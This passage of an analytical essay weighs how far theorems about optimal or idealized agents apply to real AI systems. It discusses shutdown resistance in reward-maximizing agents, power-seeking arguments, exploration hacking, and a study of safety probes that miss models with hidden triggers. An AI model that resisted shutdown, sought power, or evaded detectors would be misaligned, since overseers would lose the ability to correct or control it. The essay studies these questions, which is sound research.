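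One suggestion is to make a table with a row for each alignment approach and a column for each assumption, and to rank the approaches by how well supported their assumptions are. Researchers would make progress by replacing a broad assumption, such as that some kind of training never produces strategic behaviour, with one they can justify better. The table would also make it easy to see where several approaches depend on the same doubtful assumption. Simply counting assumptions would be misleading, though, because one decisive assumption can matter more than ten harmless ones, and an author can always split one assumption into several or merge several into one.

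A more informative table would include the loss from violating each assumption. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), states each result as a boundary, the loss from crossing it and a rule for designers. For a simulator, the boundary would be exact transition probabilities, the simulation lemma would give the loss, and the rule would set how accurate the simulator must be for a given time horizon. For exploration hacking in the debate case, the loss entry would be blank, which is useful to know. Guo also tried to combine results from different areas, but four of the six pairings remain open. Developers face the same problem when a safety case relies on several theorems at once.

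### What machine-checked proof settles

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel rejects any step of a proof that doesn't follow from what has already been stated, so authors have to write down each assumption. This check would have caught the slip over exponential tails in Kwa and colleagues' theorem about light-tailed rewards.

A proof assistant's kernel does not check whether a theorem's assumptions are true, or even compatible with each other. If a theorem assumes that a reward never exceeds 1 and also that it sometimes equals 2, any conclusion follows and the kernel will accept the proof. Authors can guard against this by proving that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions, though that example might still be nothing like a trained model.

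A formal statement can also differ from what its authors meant. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must examine carefully. She adds that anyone relying on someone else's proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in question. A proof about one set of weights does not automatically apply after fine-tuning, and the agent in the debate case changes with every round of retraining.

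Proofs may also become easier to produce. Ammann notes that proving software correct has scaled poorly to large systems, and expects AI tools to change this. For the debate case, easier proofs might help researchers find a protocol that works for unstable arguments, or calculate the constants missing from the limit on total loss. Researchers would still need experiments with people to find out how often judges are wrong about research questions.

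## Arguments for and against reasoning from idealized models

Researchers rarely know how far a trained system is from meeting a theorem's assumptions, so anyone who applies the theorem anyway needs some other reason to trust it. A common reason is that real systems are heading towards the ideal. This argument from the limit has three premises:

1. Training moves a system towards the optimal policy for its objective.
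2. More capable systems are closer to that policy.
3. What holds for the optimal policy also holds for policies near it.

If all three are true, theorems about optimal agents are roughly true of very capable systems and become more accurate as the systems improve.

### Testing the argument from the limit

The proofs that training reaches an optimal policy mostly cover tabular methods, and training can stop short of the optimum even in tiny problems. Suppose the corridor robot heads right with probability p. If it does, it continues to the far shelf with probability q and otherwise stalls and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9(1 − p) + 1.458pq, so going right more often helps only if q is above 0.62. Training starts with p and q at 0.1 and repeatedly adjusts each in proportion to its effect on the reward. p falls to 0 before q reaches 0.12, and q then stops changing because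 it no longer affects the reward. Training has converged, but the robot earns only 62% of the optimal reward.

The claim that more capable systems are closer to optimal is plausible for one fixed task, if capability means a higher score. But developers give better systems harder tasks. An agent that picks the best action 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. If its error rate falls tenfold and its developers switch to 1,000-step tasks, it still completes 37% of them without a mistake.

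A policy can earn nearly the maximum reward and still behave very differently from an optimal policy. Suppose each task is worth 100 points, and in one task out of 1,000 a shutdown request arrives halfway through. Complying forfeits 50 points, so an agent that always complies loses 0.05 points per task on average and can still score 99.95% of the maximum. Only an agent that scores higher than that must sometimes resist. If a request arrived in every task, complying would forfeit half the reward, and even a mediocre agent would have to resist to keep its score. Results about optimal policies therefore carry over most reliably to situations that account for a large share of the reward, and shutdown requests are usually too rare to do so.

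### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disputed the relevance of optimal policies in a discussion with Turner on Ngo's page of short posts. Ngo argued that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck in a local optimum and never form anything like a goal. He then said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. As an example, he said that an optimal human would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do.

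Turner defended studying optimal policies. He noted that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, though he admitted that the proofs cover tabular versions that nobody uses for serious problems. He also argued that anyone whose safety proposal fails at the optimum needs a strong explanation of why realistic training would be safe. This is a good reason to study the optimum even if no system reaches it, because a proposal that is safe only while training falls short may become unsafe when training improves. He compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a spherical cow rolling downhill, a reasonable place to start before adding detail.

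Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so the model predicted that the hill would collapse into a black hole. In his view, an optimal tabular policy is "a cheat sheet" and AIXI is brute-force search, so neither is a simplified version of skill or intelligence. Ngo and Turner disagreed about whether the idealization leaves out details that researchers can add back later or describes a different phenomenon.

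Turner's best defence relies on an analogy with chess rather than on the argument from the limit. He could predict that Garry Kasparov would not let him give checkmate in two moves, even though he could not predict Kasparov's opening move. Likewise, if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too. This requires the agent to be at least as good as people at comparing plans and to have a goal of the relevant kind. Ngo's last objection was that training may not produce such a goal. For example, networks might easily learn to follow rules and hardly ever learn to plan towards outcomes.

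Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He now thinks the power-seeking theorems are interesting when applied to goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than to optimal policies for a training reward. If he is right, the theorems still apply to agents that plan this way, but researchers need evidence about an agent's internal workings to know whether it is one of them.

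### Uses that do not need the limit

Even an unrealistic theorem or toy example can refute a general claim, provided the claim covers the case it describes. For instance, Carey's example of a cooperative robot with a sign error in its reward function counts against the claim that cooperative agents always accept shutdown, but not against a claim limited to language models trained in a particular way.

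Impossibility results transfer to real systems when the idealization makes the agent stronger than any real one. If an observer with unlimited, exact data cannot tell two reward functions apart, an observer with limited data of the same kind can't either. Results that rely on the worst possible environment may not transfer, because real environments may be much less difficult. *How theory can help AI safety* uses chaos theory to illustrate how theorems can show that a goal is impractical. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week. This conclusion depends on the observed doubling time as well as the mathematics. The essay also expresses hope that theorists will find a mathematical description of a corrigible system, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, so that engineers can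 build to it.

Stating a theorem can also clarify concepts. A commenter on *A Brief Case for Theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that stating a theorem and its intermediate steps can be most of the work. Turner and colleagues' exact definition of power shows how this can clarify a concept. It allowed Thorstad to point out that an agent might seek this kind of power to benefit humanity. The everyday word "power" can mean either the ability to achieve one's goals or dominance over other people, which makes the difference easy to miss.

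Theorems can suggest experiments too. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) recommends taking an idea from a simplified setting, working out what pattern it would produce in a real model, and testing for that pattern. For example, researchers have proved that when a straight line can separate two classes, training with certain common losses keeps turning the line towards the position that leaves the widest margin between it and the nearest examples. A similar result holds for a family of deep networks, which suggests that the margin should keep growing after a network has classified every training example correctly. It did in experiments on image-recognition networks.

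This method works only if rival explanations predict something different. Diaz-Rodriguez also describes a hypothetical study based on a theory of a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model weigh earlier words. The theory predicts that longer prompts make a model more likely to stay on topic, and the study confirms this on prompts of 10 to 200 tokens. But a longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so almost any good predictor would show this pattern. The study's control, a simple recurrent network without attention, does not show the pattern, but that might be because it is a worse predictor.

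### High confidence and omitted variables

Cinera, the pseudonymous writer of the post about theorems, defends them more ambitiously. Cinera wants safety arguments that still hold when a system becomes more capable, meets unfamiliar situations, or builds successors, and doubts that anything less rigorous than a formal argument can achieve this. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe whenever X is true. If X is 99% likely, the system is at least 99% likely to be safe. The proof is useful if we are more confident in X than we already were in the system's safety.

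However, the assumption X usually combines many conditions, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them, as in the safety case for debate. One commenter added that variables outside the theorem may matter more than those inside it. In the commenter's story, a team uses differential equations to prove that its training process produces a safe system. But real training moves in finite steps, and at a critical point one of these steps sends the system in the wrong direction.

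A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. If training adjusts a number x continuously to reduce the loss x², x always approaches 0. If training instead takes separate gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x still approaches 0. With a learning rate of 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after 20 steps x is about 38 times its starting value.

Cinera replied that a theorem whose conditions don't match reality is a bad theorem, and that researchers should start from minimal conditions, test each result, and build on the ones that survive. Cinera's example of success was that theorems about algorithms apply to real computers with only minor adjustments. The learning-rate problem can be fixed in a similar way, since the result holds for any rate between 0 and 1 and developers know the rate they use. But this fix works only for variables that somebody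 has noticed. The comparison with computers is also too favourable, because engineers build computers to behave like the theoretical model, while nobody designs a neural network's learned behaviour that way.

Cinera accepts that theorems matter less if developers can learn from failures and correct them before systems become dangerous. Another commenter concluded that people who expect only one chance should work on getting more chances. This is good advice where more chances are possible, but developers still need some theory to judge whether failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. Critics of formal methods answer that this theory doesn't have to consist of theorems, since programmers predict how new code will behave without proving it correct.

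### Strong optimization and the worst case

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that strong optimization makes mathematical precision necessary. A draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. A system that searches through many options can therefore find flaws that random tests would miss.

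Strong optimization can also magnify small errors in the target. Suppose a program draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the one farthest from 0.499. With 10 draws, it picks a number from the upper half of the range about 51% of the time. With 10,000 draws, it picks one from the lower half only once in a billion runs. Changing the target from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses these odds. A theorem about the limit of unlimited search therefore predicts the results of strong search very well if it has exactly the right target, but it is a poor guide to weak search.

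Garrabrant's opening example supports a different conclusion, that informal estimates are less risky for fixed facts than for options that a system will search through. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that no number above 1 does so in every base from 2 to 6, but by a rough probability estimate, one is very unlikely to exist. A reader objected that no superintelligence could create such a number if none exists.

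Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* warns researchers against assuming that the optimization they must deal with is limited. Conjecture, an AI safety company, says engineers know roughly how much force a bridge must withstand, but nobody knows a useful limit on how strongly future AI systems will optimize. It cites theoretical computer science as a field that works without such limits. Computer scientists aim for guarantees that hold even in the worst case, because it is hard to model the exact situations in which people will use an algorithm. Conjecture calls assuming a limit merely to get a proof "not an argument, just a wish", and says researchers should instead solve the problem without a limit, find a realistic one, or enforce one.

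A lock with an eight-digit code illustrates the difference. There are 100 million codes, so an attacker limited to a million guesses succeeds 1% of the time, and an attacker without a limit always succeeds. If the lock allows only three guesses, the chance is three in 100 million, however clever the attacker. But Conjecture also warns that strong optimization exploits whatever a model leaves out. For example, if the code uses eight different digits and their buttons are visibly worn, only 40,320 orders remain, and three guesses succeed one time in 13,440.

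Worst-case reasoning favours impossibility results and limits that people enforce from outside the agent. It gives little weight to average-case guarantees, such as those from independent tests. It can also be too strict. No learner can be sure of avoiding the bad button on an unlabelled machine, so requiring safety in every environment rules out every design and can't help developers choose between them.

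Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims that ordinary training pushes models towards a worst case, in which no efficient detector can recognize their misalignment. The evidence is weak, because the experiments used models with only 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the failure of particular detectors doesn't show that every efficient detector would fail. The impossibility theorem assumes that whatever triggers the bad behaviour is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function, but Haralambiev calls the trigger's actual complexity an open question.

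### Partial laws and missing premises

Thorstad (2026), building on Gallow, contends that the argument for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about a system's architecture, its capacity to learn, and its training environment, though many people have thought it needs few assumptions about what AI agents are like. He also distinguishes between the claims that gaining power would help agents achieve their goals and that agents will pursue it, which people often conflate. Theorems about optimal choice can support the first claim, but moving to the second requires evidence about the agents.

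On this view, the theorems remain valid conditional results, and anyone who supplies the missing premises can use them. Turner's later interpretation adds one such premise, that the agent plans with an internal goal. The reassuring conclusion that trained systems will not seek power also requires premises about architecture and training, and a chatbot's answers to moral questions provide only some of them.

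Diaz-Rodriguez's position is less demanding of theorists, because it accepts theorems that hold only in limited circumstances. It draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued in 1983 that scientific laws are partial in this way. For example, the law of free fall implies that a sheet of paper dropped from 2 metres lands after 0.64 seconds, but the paper takes longer because the law ignores air resistance. The law is still useful for a steel ball, and experiments show where it stops being so. Likewise, the fixed-kernel theory describes the early training of wide networks and becomes less accurate as their features change.

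This view does not count against any theorem whose consequences researchers can look for in real models. It gives less support to results that constrain behavior only in the infinite limit, such as the logical induction criterion. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts, however, that some theory is valuable as mathematics even if it explains no current model.

Idealized models are harder to check in safety research than in physics. Physicists can drop a sheet of paper to find out where the law of free fall fails. Developers can safely test whether small agents resist shutdown in a simulation, but not whether a highly capable agent would do so in the real world. A pattern that appears in every small model may disappear in a larger one, just as a physical law can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it.
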